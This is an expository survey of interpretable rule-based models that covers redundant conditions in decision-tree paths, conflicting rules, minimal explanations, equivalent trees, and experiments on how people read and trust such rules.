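The background knowledge is that every input has $b$ or $w$ (or both), and that every input with $d$ also has $f$.

In rule 3, $f$ is locally redundant. An input with $c$ and $d$ must have $f$ anyway, so deleting the literal adds no inputs. In the same way, "over 40" is locally redundant in a rule that already requires "over 60". The solver confirms that a literal $l$ is locally redundant if it cannot satisfy

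$$K\wedge (L_i\setminus\{l\})\wedge\neg l.$$

In rule 1, $b$ is globally redundant. Deleting it adds the inputs that have $a$ but not $b$. Since every input has $b$ or $w$, these inputs all have $w$, so rule 2 already gives them outcome 1. For this check, the solver combines the formula above with the negations of the other rules that have the same prediction:

$$K\wedge (L_i\setminus\{l\})\wedge\neg l\wedge\neg L_{i_1}\wedge\dots\wedge\neg L_{i_z}.$$

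If the solver can satisfy the first formula but not this one, the literal is globally redundant. Checking a literal therefore takes at most two solver calls, so checking 400 rules with three literals each takes up to 2,400.

Local redundancy is easier for a reader to notice than global redundancy, because it depends only on the rule and on what is possible. The reader has to compare the rule with others, which may be far away on the page, to notice global redundancy.

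Deleting $b$ turns rule 1 into "IF a THEN outcome 1", which makes rule 2 redundant. A program that deletes literals should therefore recheck the rules afterwards. Removing $b$ and rule 2 would still leave a conflict, because an input with $a$, $c$ and $d$ satisfies both remaining rules.

### When the fired rule is the explanation

Siala and colleagues prove a result about rules in which each literal specifies a feature's exact value, as every literal on a yes/no feature does. If such a rule fires and has no negative overlap with any other rule, the features it uses are a sufficient explanation for the prediction. Any input with the same values on those features also fires the rule, and no rule with a different prediction can fire on that input, so the prediction stays the same.

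The second result is that the explanation is also minimal if the set has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant literal. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that one feature could be dropped from the explanation. Deleting the corresponding literal from the rule would then change no prediction, so, according to the proof, the literal must have been redundant.

This last step fails when the default rule makes the same prediction as the rule that fired. The definition of redundancy considers only what the other rules cover and ignores the inputs left to the default. This set is a counterexample:

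- IF arrears AND no income THEN refuse
- IF no arrears AND income THEN grant
- Default: refuse

It makes the same decisions as the original loan list. The two rules never conflict, because one requires arrears and the other excludes them. No literal is redundant under the definition. Deleting "no income" from the first rule, for example, would make it cover applicants with arrears and an income, whom no other refusal rule covers.

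An applicant with arrears and no income matches the first rule, so the reason read from the rule set is "arrears and no income". Either condition alone guarantees a refusal, however, because an applicant who meets only one of them falls through to the default, which is also refusal. The explanation is therefore correct but has twice as many conditions as it needs.

The result holds if we also require that either the default never fires or it predicts a different outcome from the rule in question. Another repair is to call a literal redundant whenever deleting it changes no prediction, including the default's. Under this definition, a rule that shares the default's prediction in a set without conflicts can lose a literal if the shortened rule still conflicts with no other rule. In the example, "IF arrears THEN refuse" cannot fire together with the rule for granting, so "no income" is redundant.

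The restriction to exact values also matters for minimality. Take a bank with these rules:

- IF over 40 AND home THEN grant
- IF over 60 THEN grant
- Default: refuse

The rules do not conflict, no literal is redundant, and the default outcome differs from the outcome of both rules. A 65-year-old homeowner satisfies the first rule, which suggests "age and home" as the explanation, but being 65 is enough under the second rule. When rules contain thresholds, a reader who stops at the first rule that fires can therefore still give a reason that includes an unnecessary condition. That reason is still sufficient, because holding the applicant's age at 65 keeps both age conditions true.

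### Cases that no rule describes

When a case gets the default outcome, the model gives no condition for the decision. A common design decides many cases this way because it has rules for only the positive outcome and gives every other case the negative one. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) describes this design as customary, for the sake of interpretability. The models in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016) also classify a case as positive if it satisfies at least one rule.

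Rudin's lending model has the same form, but with rules for refusals. Such a set has no negative overlap, so any rule that fires is a sufficient explanation. To explain a decision made by the default, someone can pick one unmet condition from each rule, but if 40 rules share no features, the explanation needs 40 features.

The designer therefore determines who gets a short reason by choosing which outcome the rules cover. A bank with rules only for approvals would have short reasons for successful applicants but none for rejected applicants, who are the most likely to ask for them.

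### Building a set that people can explain by reading it

For yes/no features, people can explain every decision by reading the rule that fired if the set meets three conditions:

- At least one rule fires on every possible input.
- Rules with different predictions never fire on the same possible input.
- Deleting any literal would change a prediction.

The first two conditions ensure that a reader can always find a sufficient reason for a prediction in the rules, and the third makes that reason minimal. A SAT solver can check whether a given rule set meets all three, but learning a set that meets them is harder.

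*Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models* (Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes several versions of the problem of learning the smallest decision set that fits the training data. The difficulty of each version depends on how it treats overlap between rules. *No silver bullet* (2023) reported that no rigorous method guaranteed both that rules never conflict and that every input gets a prediction. It also cited a 2018 conjecture that learning such sets is computationally hard.

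Decision trees offer a way round the problem. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) notes that the paths of a tree have no overlap, though they have to fit together in a restricted form. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets* (2023), start from a learned tree and replace its paths with minimal sufficient explanations drawn from those paths. From the six paths of the original loan tree, this produces three different rules:

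- IF arrears THEN refuse
- IF no income THEN refuse
- IF no arrears AND income THEN grant

Every input follows some path in the tree, so at least one rule fires and no default is needed. Two rules with different predictions cannot fire together, because the tree makes only one prediction per input and any rule that fires matches it. Both refusal rules fire for someone with arrears and no income, who can then see both reasons, whereas the tree would show only one path.

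Huang and Marques-Silva also apply the idea to a tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One path checks the patient's age, skin spots, stiff neck, vomiting and "zone", a feature with three possible values. Only age and zone matter for that prediction, because the tree always predicts the disease if the patient is over 5 and the zone is 0.

The method doesn't improve the tree's predictions. It also removes the sequence of questions that leads a reader to the right path, so finding a rule that fires may take longer in a large set. Huang and Marques-Silva recommend it for settings where there is too little time or power to run an explanation program for each decision.

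Replacing the rules with even shorter ones that are usually but not always right would bring conflicts back. In another of their examples, a tree with three features makes the same prediction for 15 of the 16 inputs that share a particular value of the third feature. A rule based on that value alone would be short and correct for about 94 per cent of those inputs, but on the remaining one it would contradict the rule that explains the tree's actual prediction.

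Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that proposals to use interpretable models instead of complex ones have been "largely discredited". His own work with Huang gives a reason to doubt such a broad claim, because it produces readable models whose rules are correct and minimal explanations. The proofs do show that a model's IF-THEN rules are not necessarily correct and minimal explanations.

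## Measurements on models that standard tools learn

Tree paths can contain useless conditions and rules can contradict each other, but proofs cannot establish how often this happens in practice. To measure that, researchers train models with standard software on public data and run logical checks on them. These checks require only the text of the model, not human readers or records of later outcomes.

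### Useless conditions on tree paths

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on public data sets with ITI, a program from the 1990s, and IAI (Interpretable AI), a newer product. They limited the IAI trees to six questions per path. For every path, they checked whether only some of the path's features were enough to guarantee the prediction.

Their results for IAI cover 30 data sets. In 27 of them the tree had at least one padded path, and in a typical tree about a third of the paths were padded. Here are some of the trees:

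| Data set | Test accuracy | Paths | Padded paths | Possible inputs that follow a padded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 96% | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| mushroom | 100% | 20 | 80% | 44% |
| lending | 73% | 23 | 73% | 80% |
| heart-c | 65% | 22 | 36% | 18% |
| adult | 78% | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| recidivism | 61% | 53 | 28% | 22% |
| letter | 58% | 64 | 1% | 0% |

On paths that contained unnecessary features, those features made up an average of 17 to 45 per cent of the total, depending on the data set. On the worst path in the tree for the car data set, only one feature in five was necessary.

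Padding has little to do with accuracy. The mushroom tree classified nearly every test case correctly although four-fifths of its paths were padded, while the letter tree had almost no padding and misclassified 42 per cent of its test cases. The number of possible outcomes probably matters more. A condition is useless only if the inputs it excludes get the same prediction elsewhere in the tree, and this happens less often when the tree has to distinguish 26 letters. Siala and colleagues later found a moderate negative correlation between the number of outcomes in a classification tree and this kind of redundancy.

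Better learning algorithms do not eliminate padding. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from programs that search for the best small tree instead of choosing questions greedily, and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were padded. Most of the example trees they collected from textbooks and surveys also contained padding.

### Explanations for recorded cases

The last column of the table counts every possible input equally, including combinations that may be rare or absent among real people. *No silver bullet* instead measured the explanations that a reader would give for the cases in each data set. It used trees from ITI and IAI, and decision lists from CN2, a well-known rule learner. The explanation for a tree was the path. For a list, it was the rule that fired plus one failed condition from each earlier rule. A program then removed features until the explanation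 was minimal, and the redundancy was

$$\frac{\text{features removed}}{\text{features in the original explanation}}.$$

For the loan applicant with an income, a home and no arrears, both the loan tree and the loan list give three features when two are enough, so the redundancy is one third.

On the worst data set for each tool, average redundancy was about 50 per cent for CN2 lists, about 60 per cent for IAI trees, and higher still for ITI trees. Many data sets included cases whose explanations had no redundancy, while in others some explanations were 80 to 100 per cent redundant. An explanation is 100 per cent redundant only when the model gives everyone the same prediction, so that no feature matters. The program stopped at the first minimal explanation it reached, and a search for the smallest one would have produced higher figures.

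The IAI trees in this audit had at most eight conditions per path, but some trees proposed for medicine are much deeper. *No silver bullet* examined a tree from a 2020 clinical paper on diagnosing coronary artery disease. The tree's longest paths have 19 conditions, and on one of them, which ends in a positive diagnosis, at least 10 are unnecessary. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev could not obtain the tree in machine-readable form, so they found the 10 by hand and may have missed others. Their count is for this path only and is not an average across patients.

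These audits date from 2022 and 2023 and covered only padding. Since then, researchers have tested other tools, looked for contradictions between rules and compared whole trees. Programs that produce the shorter explanations have also improved. For example, a 2026 method by Takemura and colleagues generates several kinds of formal explanation for both single trees and collections of trees.

### Redundancy in four toolkits

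Siala and colleagues ran the broadest of the later audits in 2025. They learned trees with scikit-learn, which builds them greedily, and with IAI, which searches for optimal trees. They learned rule sets with Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, and with Boomer, which specialises in rules. For every tool except Boomer, they tried a range of settings and kept the best. They repeated each run four times, so several of the models come from the same data. They limited the checks to one hour per model.

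They counted a literal as redundant if deleting it from its rule or path did not change which inputs were covered for each outcome. By this measure, 8 of the 16 literals in the loan tree's six paths are redundant: all six about home ownership, and "no arrears" on the two paths that refuse people for lack of income.

A literal is locally redundant if the rest of its path implies it, and globally redundant if other paths cover the cases it excludes. The audit counts the two kinds separately. All the redundant literals in the loan tree are globally redundant. The percentages below are averages over the trees that had at least one such literal.

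| Trees | Learned | Timed out | Average number of paths | Local redundancy | Global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 21 | 35 | 7% in 123 trees | 33% in 175 trees |
| IAI, classification | 177 | 0 | 17 | 3% in 82 trees | 10% in 135 trees |
| scikit-learn, regression | 28 | 8 | 70 | 18% in 20 trees | none |
| IAI, regression | 28 | 0 | 56 | 15% in 25 trees | under 1% in 2 trees |

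All 175 scikit-learn classification trees for which the checks finished had globally redundant literals, which made up a third of their literals on average. Regression trees, which predict a number instead of a category, had almost none, because two paths rarely predict exactly the same number. But they often tested one feature several times, which left them with more local redundancy.

Siala and colleagues suggest that optimal trees tend to be less redundant, since IAI did better than scikit-learn. Size may explain part of the difference. The IAI classification trees had half as many paths as the scikit-learn ones, and the settings limited them to 7 levels of questions instead of 9. Izza and colleagues found optimal trees that were heavily padded, which is another reason for caution.

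The rule sets from Orange and Boomer had hardly any redundant literals, but 16 of the Orange sets and 42 of the Boomer sets contained whole rules that repeated others. A tree cannot have this fault, because each path covers inputs that no other path covers.

Testing every literal took longest, averaging nearly 15 minutes for a scikit-learn regression tree. The averages leave out the 57 of 736 models that timed out. If those were mainly large models, the figures for regression trees are probably too low, because local redundancy in scikit-learn's regression trees rose strongly with the number of paths.

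### Rules that contradict each other

Siala and colleagues also ran their pairwise check for negative overlap. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50 per cent conflicted in Orange's rule sets and 99 per cent in Boomer's.

Boomer's high figure follows from its design. It uses *boosting*, in which each new rule adds an amount to a running score to correct the errors of earlier rules. The final score determines the prediction, so the rules are supposed to fire together. Siala and colleagues say they expected extensive overlap and report it for completeness. The count may also include rules that agree. An average Boomer set had 97 rules with 49 different outputs, although it was predicting a single label. This suggests that the audit counted a rule adding 0.2 to the score and a rule adding 0.3 as having different predictions, even though both push the decision the same way.

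Boomer's design is still a problem for readers because no single rule explains a decision when the other rules that apply may outweigh it. Boomer's models were right on about 95 per cent of test cases and Orange's on about 71 per cent, but the two tools used different data, so these figures do not show that adding up conflicting rules improves accuracy.

Orange's result matters more to people who expect to read rules one at a time. Its average rule set had 175 rules with only two or three literals each, and rules this short overlap easily.

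The audit ruled out impossible combinations only when the conditions concerned the same feature, such as a length that is both 17 and greater than 30. Siala and colleagues give the example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above a certain level, but their automatic procedure did not generate constraints like this between different features. Some of the conflicts may therefore concern inputs that cannot occur.

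Even rules that conflict on a possible input may rarely conflict on real cases. Suppose a bank's only two rules grant loans to applicants with an income and a home, and refuse applicants in arrears. The rules conflict, so the audit would report that 100 per cent of pairs conflict. If 2 per cent of the bank's applicants have an income, a home and arrears, the rules disagree about only those applicants. Conversely, one conflicting pair among a hundred could affect most applicants if both rules are very general. The percentage of conflicting pairs therefore does not measure how many decisions depend on the tie-break. It does show that readers can't assume a rule guarantees its prediction, since a single possible exception breaks the guarantee.

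### Conflicts between added explanations

Siala and colleagues ran the same check on explanations of black boxes. Anchors, a well-known tool from 2018, explains a single prediction of any model with a rule that is meant to be sufficient for that prediction. The Anchors paper left open how to find explanations that might conflict. Siala and colleagues reproduced its experiments on three data sets, about income, reoffending and loans, with four kinds of model for each. They generated an explanation for every case in the validation data and compared the resulting rules.

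Conflicts appeared in all 12 combinations. The share of rule pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25 per cent, for a random forest predicting reoffending, to 9.4 per cent, for logistic regression on loans. Even a small percentage can mean many conflicts. For a neural network predicting income, 3.6 per cent amounted to 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 rules.

When two of these explanations contradict each other about an input, at least one must be wrong, because the black box gives only one prediction for each input. Occasional errors are not surprising, since Anchors is designed for high precision, not certainty. Conflicts between rules in a rule set are not necessarily errors, because the set can have a tie-break that decides which rule prevails.

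The low percentages do not show that added explanations are more reliable than Orange's rules. Some Anchors rules had as many as 17 conditions, and long rules overlap less often because they apply to fewer inputs. Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tended to have a lower percentage of conflicting pairs. The loan data fit this pattern poorly, because logistic regression had by far the highest percentage there even though its test accuracy, 83.5 per cent, was almost the highest of the four models.

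### One set of decisions, many trees

The loan tree splits first on home ownership, which never affects its decisions. A greedy algorithm can easily produce such a tree. Suppose a bank trains a tree on 100 past decisions that followed the loan list. The bank granted 50 loans. It refused 25 applicants who had an income but were in arrears, and 25 who had neither arrears nor an income. Forty of the 50 successful applicants owned a home, compared with 10 of the 50 who were refused.

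Before any split, the Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting on home ownership lowers it to 0.32, while splitting on arrears or income lowers it only to 0.33. The algorithm therefore splits on home ownership first. It still has to split on arrears and income in both branches, and the resulting tree makes the same decisions as one that doesn't use home ownership.

The two trees are predictively equivalent, but an analyst can draw different conclusions from them about which features matter. A feature's *Gini importance*, a common measure, is the total drop in impurity at the questions that use the feature. Home ownership accounts for 0.18 of the total drop of 0.5 in the larger tree, or 36 per cent, but has zero importance in the smaller tree.

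The problem remains even without the useless feature. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) built two trees for an outcome that requires two conditions, each true half the time and independent of the other. Whichever condition comes second gets twice the importance of the first, because the first question lowers the impurity from 0.375 to 0.25 and the second lowers it from 0.25 to 0. In a larger test, they learned three equivalent trees for an outcome that depended on 10 of 12 features. The importance scores varied widely from tree to tree, and some of the 10 relevant features scored barely higher than the two irrelevant ones.

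McTavish and colleagues measured how common equivalent trees are by using a program that lists every tree in the Rashomon set, meaning those close to the best. Trees could have up to three levels of questions, and each endpoint counted against a tree as much as one percentage point of error. The COMPAS data set, which records whether 6,907 people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, had an average of 12,785 near-optimal trees. Leaving out trees with a final question whose answers both lead to the same prediction reduced this to 3,913. Only 2,135 of the trees differed in their logic. On 11 of the 12 data sets, removing equivalent trees cut the total by at least half. The other data set was so simple that it had only two near-optimal trees.

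Rudin, a co-author of this work, argues that an expert can choose the most sensible of many equally accurate trees. The results show that the expert has far fewer real alternatives than there are trees, because many of the trees are different ways of writing the same decisions.

Duplicates also distort measurements of importance across the whole set, because a decision that can be written as many different trees is counted many times. McTavish and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known right answers, and removing the duplicates brought the estimates 22 to 23 per cent closer to those answers. On COMPAS the correction was statistically clear but small, shifting the distributions for age, juvenile crimes and prior offences by at most about 4 to 7 percentage points. In data on reoffending in the Netherlands, the largest shift was 23 percentage points.

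### Correcting the count

McTavish and colleagues identified equivalent trees by converting each tree into a shortest logical formula and comparing the formulas. In their 2025 paper on predictive equivalence, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev pointed out that the same decisions can have two different shortest formulas, so the comparison is reliable only if the program always picks the same one. McTavish and colleagues had stated this requirement and proved that the method is correct when it holds. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that anyone can formally guarantee that the software meets it.

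If the software failed, its only error would be to count equivalent trees as different. The reported number of distinct trees might therefore be too high but not too low, and the finding that many trees are duplicates would still hold.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compared paths directly instead of using the formulas. Two trees differ if and only if some input can follow a path to one prediction in the first tree and a path to another prediction in the second. A program can check all pairs of paths in polynomial time. The old method was still running after 150,000 seconds, nearly two days, on a 45-node tree they had designed to be difficult for it. The new test took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes. This speed matters for large trees, but the trees McTavish and colleagues counted had at most eight endpoints.

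A second correction changed the counts themselves. The original method treated "over 40" and "over 60" as unrelated features, so two trees could count as different because they disagreed about people who are over 60 but not over 40. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, removed this error:

| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Distinct trees, 2025 method | Distinct trees, 2026 method |
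|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 | 436 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 4,657 | 4,267 |
| Credit (FICO) | 8,086 | 1,154 | 752 |

The COMPAS set thus contains about 20 trees for every distinct set of decisions. The two papers report the same totals but give different tolerances, 0.02 and 0.01, for how close to the best a tree had to be. This does not affect the comparison between the columns.

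The new method is also faster on large collections. It keeps a list of test inputs on which the trees found so far give different patterns of predictions, so it fully compares each new tree with at most one earlier tree, the one with the same pattern.

The breast cancer count hardly changed because, according to the 2026 paper, the method only recognises dependencies between conditions on the same feature. The features include the area, radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, which depend on one another. Trees that disagree only about nuclei with a large area and a tiny perimeter therefore still count as different. The audit of conflicting rules had the same limitation.

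McTavish and colleagues also applied the method to AdaBoost, which combines the weighted votes of many trees. They learned 100 small trees per data set, replaced each with the smallest equivalent tree and merged duplicates. On COMPAS, only about a quarter of the trees were distinct, and the compressed model had a fifth of the original endpoints. On most of the other data sets, it had between 73 and 85 per cent of them. Compression did not change the predicted probabilities for any possible input.

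### When the wording affects a decision

Removing a redundant condition from a tree changes no prediction. The heart-disease path would lead to the same diagnosis with 9 conditions as with 19. The audit could not show whether that diagnosis was right or whether the extra conditions had ever misled a doctor. Finding out whether they had would take experiments with readers or records from a clinic. Finding a conflict between two rules also does not show which one gives the better decision.

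Padding can affect a decision when information is missing. If the bank does not know whether an applicant owns a home, an officer who follows the loan tree cannot get past the first question, even though arrears and income are enough to determine the answer. McTavish and colleagues simulated this in their 2025 paper by deleting values at random from the test data. With half the values missing, a program that used the tree's logic could determine the tree's prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as one that followed the path, depending on the data set.

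They also gave each feature an invented price and compared ways of buying the features needed for a prediction. On every data set but one, buying features in the order of the tree's questions cost more than buying them in an order chosen to settle the prediction cheaply. In the exception, the tree had only one question. The savings depend on the invented prices, but some real features are expensive to obtain. In a hospital, the next question on the path might require an MRI scan even though the available results already determine the model's prediction.

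## Experiments with people who read rule-based models

Logical checks can find a useless condition or a conflict between rules, but only experiments with people can show how readers interpret the rules. Researchers have asked volunteers to predict a model's output, find a change that reverses it, notice the model's mistakes, judge how convincing its rules are, and make decisions with its help. People who do well at one task may do badly at another.

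### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to work out what it will predict for a new case. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested how well people do this with decision trees and with the weights of linear models. They trained neural networks to classify wines as high or low in quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They then approximated each network with a decision tree and, separately, with a linear model. Participants saw the outcomes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they could not use what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

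The trees in this experiment were added to explain black-box networks. Participants had to match the networks' predictions, and each tree or linear model agreed with its network on 90 per cent of the cases the researchers selected. A participant who followed the tree without error would therefore have scored about 90 per cent.

In a first study, 24 undergraduates thought aloud while using the models. When they could see a decision tree, they traced the path from the top. When they were given weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only which features pushed towards which outcome. Once the tree disappeared from the screen, they had to recall features, thresholds and branches in the right order. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72.

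For the second study, the researchers recruited 340 participants online and ran more than 27,000 trials. Each participant saw trees, weights or a random mixture of the two, and made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. After each prediction they learned what the network had predicted. Another 300 people failed the screening questions about how to read the explanations, so the results come from people who had already shown some understanding.

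With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom cases and 74.8 per cent of the wine cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. From memory, they correctly predicted 63.9 per cent of each. A loan officer with a printed tree on the desk works under the first condition, and one who learned the tree in training and no longer looks at it works under the second. The people who saw weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them.

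Neither trees nor weights were better overall. When participants could see the explanation, they scored higher with trees than with weights on mushrooms (78.7 against 65.6 per cent). When they worked from memory, they scored higher with weights than with trees on wine (72.3 against 63.9 per cent). Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints and that the mushroom data fitted a simple sum less well. The earlier comparisons they review are also mixed, with some favouring rules and others weights.

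Even with the tree in view, people scored 11 to 15 percentage points lower than they would have by following it perfectly, although no path had more than three questions. Some may have departed from the tree on purpose, because the feedback showed that it was sometimes wrong about the network. The result is still a reason not to assume that people will apply a small tree correctly just because they can.

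Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested people on decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the study as finding that people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. With larger models, people gave more wrong answers, took longer and were less confident, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the 2011 study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a clear relationship of the same kind for decision trees.

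Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with decision lists in 2016. According to Lage and colleagues, people in that study were faster and more accurate with sets at describing where the model's predictions change from one outcome to another. This is probably because the reader of a list has to keep the earlier rules in mind. But when rules in a set conflict, the reader also has to know how the model breaks ties, which reduces the advantage. Half the relevant pairs of rules conflicted in the sets that Siala and colleagues learned with Orange.

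Lage and colleagues asked which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote decision sets by hand about which foods and medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and met their other criteria. Participants had to choose a suitable recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference.

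Each extra line in a decision set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra term in the outcome added about two. These effects were statistically clear in only one of the two subject areas. Each new concept (a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules) added about six seconds in both. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no clear effect.

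Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination of conditions was given its own name on a separate line. For example, a bank might define "stable" as "income AND long employment" and then write "IF stable AND no arrears THEN grant", instead of spelling out the combination in every rule. Lage and colleagues had expected such definitions to make participants faster, and suggest that the extra lines may make a rule set harder to scan.

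None of these variations had a statistically clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. The sets also had no more than ten lines apart from the definitions. The experiment therefore provides little support for using the number of rules to predict mistakes in small sets, and no evidence about a set of 400 rules. It does show that a count of rules and literals leaves out the kind of complexity that slowed readers most.

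The more recent *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed four versions of models for loans and online fraud to finance and risk professionals and AI researchers. Participants were right 92 to 100 per cent of the time when asked how a stated condition affected the prediction. This is easier than predicting the overall outcome for an applicant. For example, an officer can know that an income counts in an applicant's favour and still forget the order of the rules in the loan list.

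### Finding a change that reverses the prediction

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to a loan. To test whether people could work this out, Rawshan and colleagues asked the same 340 people to change one feature just enough to reverse the network's prediction. Each participant made 40 attempts without learning whether any had worked.

Most attempts failed. On the wine data, people succeeded in 26.8 per cent of attempts with trees and 43.6 per cent with weights. On the mushroom data, the formats did not differ significantly. In the first study, some students had repeated a change they had made for an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how participants reasoned, fitted it to their answers, and used it to attribute about 43 per cent of the attempts with trees to this habit.

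The figure of 26.8 per cent overstates how hard it is to reverse a tree's own prediction, because participants had to reverse the network's prediction instead. A participant could correctly move a wine just past one of the tree's thresholds and still fail because the network's prediction changed at a different point. In the computer model, simulated readers who had the tree in view and crossed one of its thresholds on the wine data reversed the tree's prediction 61.3 per cent of the time, but the network's only 33.2 per cent. People might therefore do much better when a tree makes the decisions itself.

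Readers would still make mistakes, because crossing a threshold may lead to another path with the same outcome. Some decisions, such as refusing a loan to an applicant with arrears and no income, can't be reversed by a single change, but Rawshan and colleagues always allowed exactly one change.

In the experiment with aliens, Lage and colleagues set an easier version of the task. They told participants what had changed and asked only whether the change affected the recommendation. These questions still took 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation. The odds of a correct answer were between 31 and 82 per cent lower, even though participants had a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. The rules defined what suited the alien, so an imperfect approximation cannot explain the difficulty.

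These results are a reason to have a program compute which change to the inputs would alter a model's decision, rather than leave people to find it. For a decision tree, a program can quickly find the smallest such change, while a reader who has just predicted the tree's output correctly may not find any. If a lender gives refused applicants a copy of its tree, they have the information needed to work out what would get them approved, but many will probably be unable to do so.

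### Noticing the model's mistakes

One argument for readable models is that people can see when the models go wrong. The most thorough test of this idea used a linear model rather than rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which they asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the experiments varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or a black box.

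As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. The test of error detection used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and anyone who could see the weights could have worked this out.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights corrected this price less than participants who saw a black box. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its actual price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worse than those who saw a black box.

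Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from the other two experiments that seeing the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

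The researchers had designed the trick apartment by looking at the model's weights, and they say this would have been much harder with a black box. So transparency helped people who were examining the model at leisure for cases it would get wrong, but not people who were pricing one apartment after another. A bank could apply this distinction by having analysts search a decision list for bad rules before anyone uses it, and by asking loan officers to form their own view of an applicant before they see the list's decision.

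It is uncertain whether these results carry over to rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the outcome might differ for other models, including decision trees and rule lists. A path with three conditions shows fewer numbers than a model with eight weights, so it may distract people less. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and people who saw its weights still overlooked the odd apartment.

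Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17 per cent less accurate. The tools were not specific to rule-based models, but the result weakens the idea that only laypeople are at risk, since practitioners like these are supposed to use such tools to find faults.

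### Finding a rule convincing

A reader who understands a rule may still not believe it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. Plausibility in this sense depends on readers' judgments, so a false rule can be very plausible.

The researchers tested the common assumption that people prefer shorter rules. In their first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 comparisons between a short and a long rule that covered the same or a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms, subjects chosen because ordinary readers could understand the rules but not reliably check them. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule did so if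 it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the relationship between length and preference with Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no relationship. The table shows the results, together with those of a second experiment that added test questions to make sure participants understood the word "and":

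| Subject | First experiment | With test questions about "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Films | −0.01 | – |

Participants preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference between longer and shorter rules on the other subjects. For cities, the preference disappeared among people who had passed the test questions, so a misreading of "and" may have caused it. In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads "applicants with an income and a home" the same way will think the rule covers more people than it does.

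People still preferred longer rules for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this preference with research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes that option resemble Linda more closely, and people mistake the resemblance for probability.

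In a further experiment, on films, participants were told how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. They tended to prefer the rule with the higher success rate ($\tau$ = 0.24), but the number of cases had no clear effect on their preference. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 per cent). A difference of one percentage point means almost nothing with only 55 films, but a reader who looks only at the success rate will choose the second rule.

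People also preferred rules with at least one condition that seemed relevant to them. For cities, the correlation between preference for a rule and how relevant its most relevant-looking condition seemed was 0.31. This may help explain why padding can go unnoticed. Home ownership sounds relevant to a loan, so "income and home" may well convince an officer even though it does not guarantee a loan.

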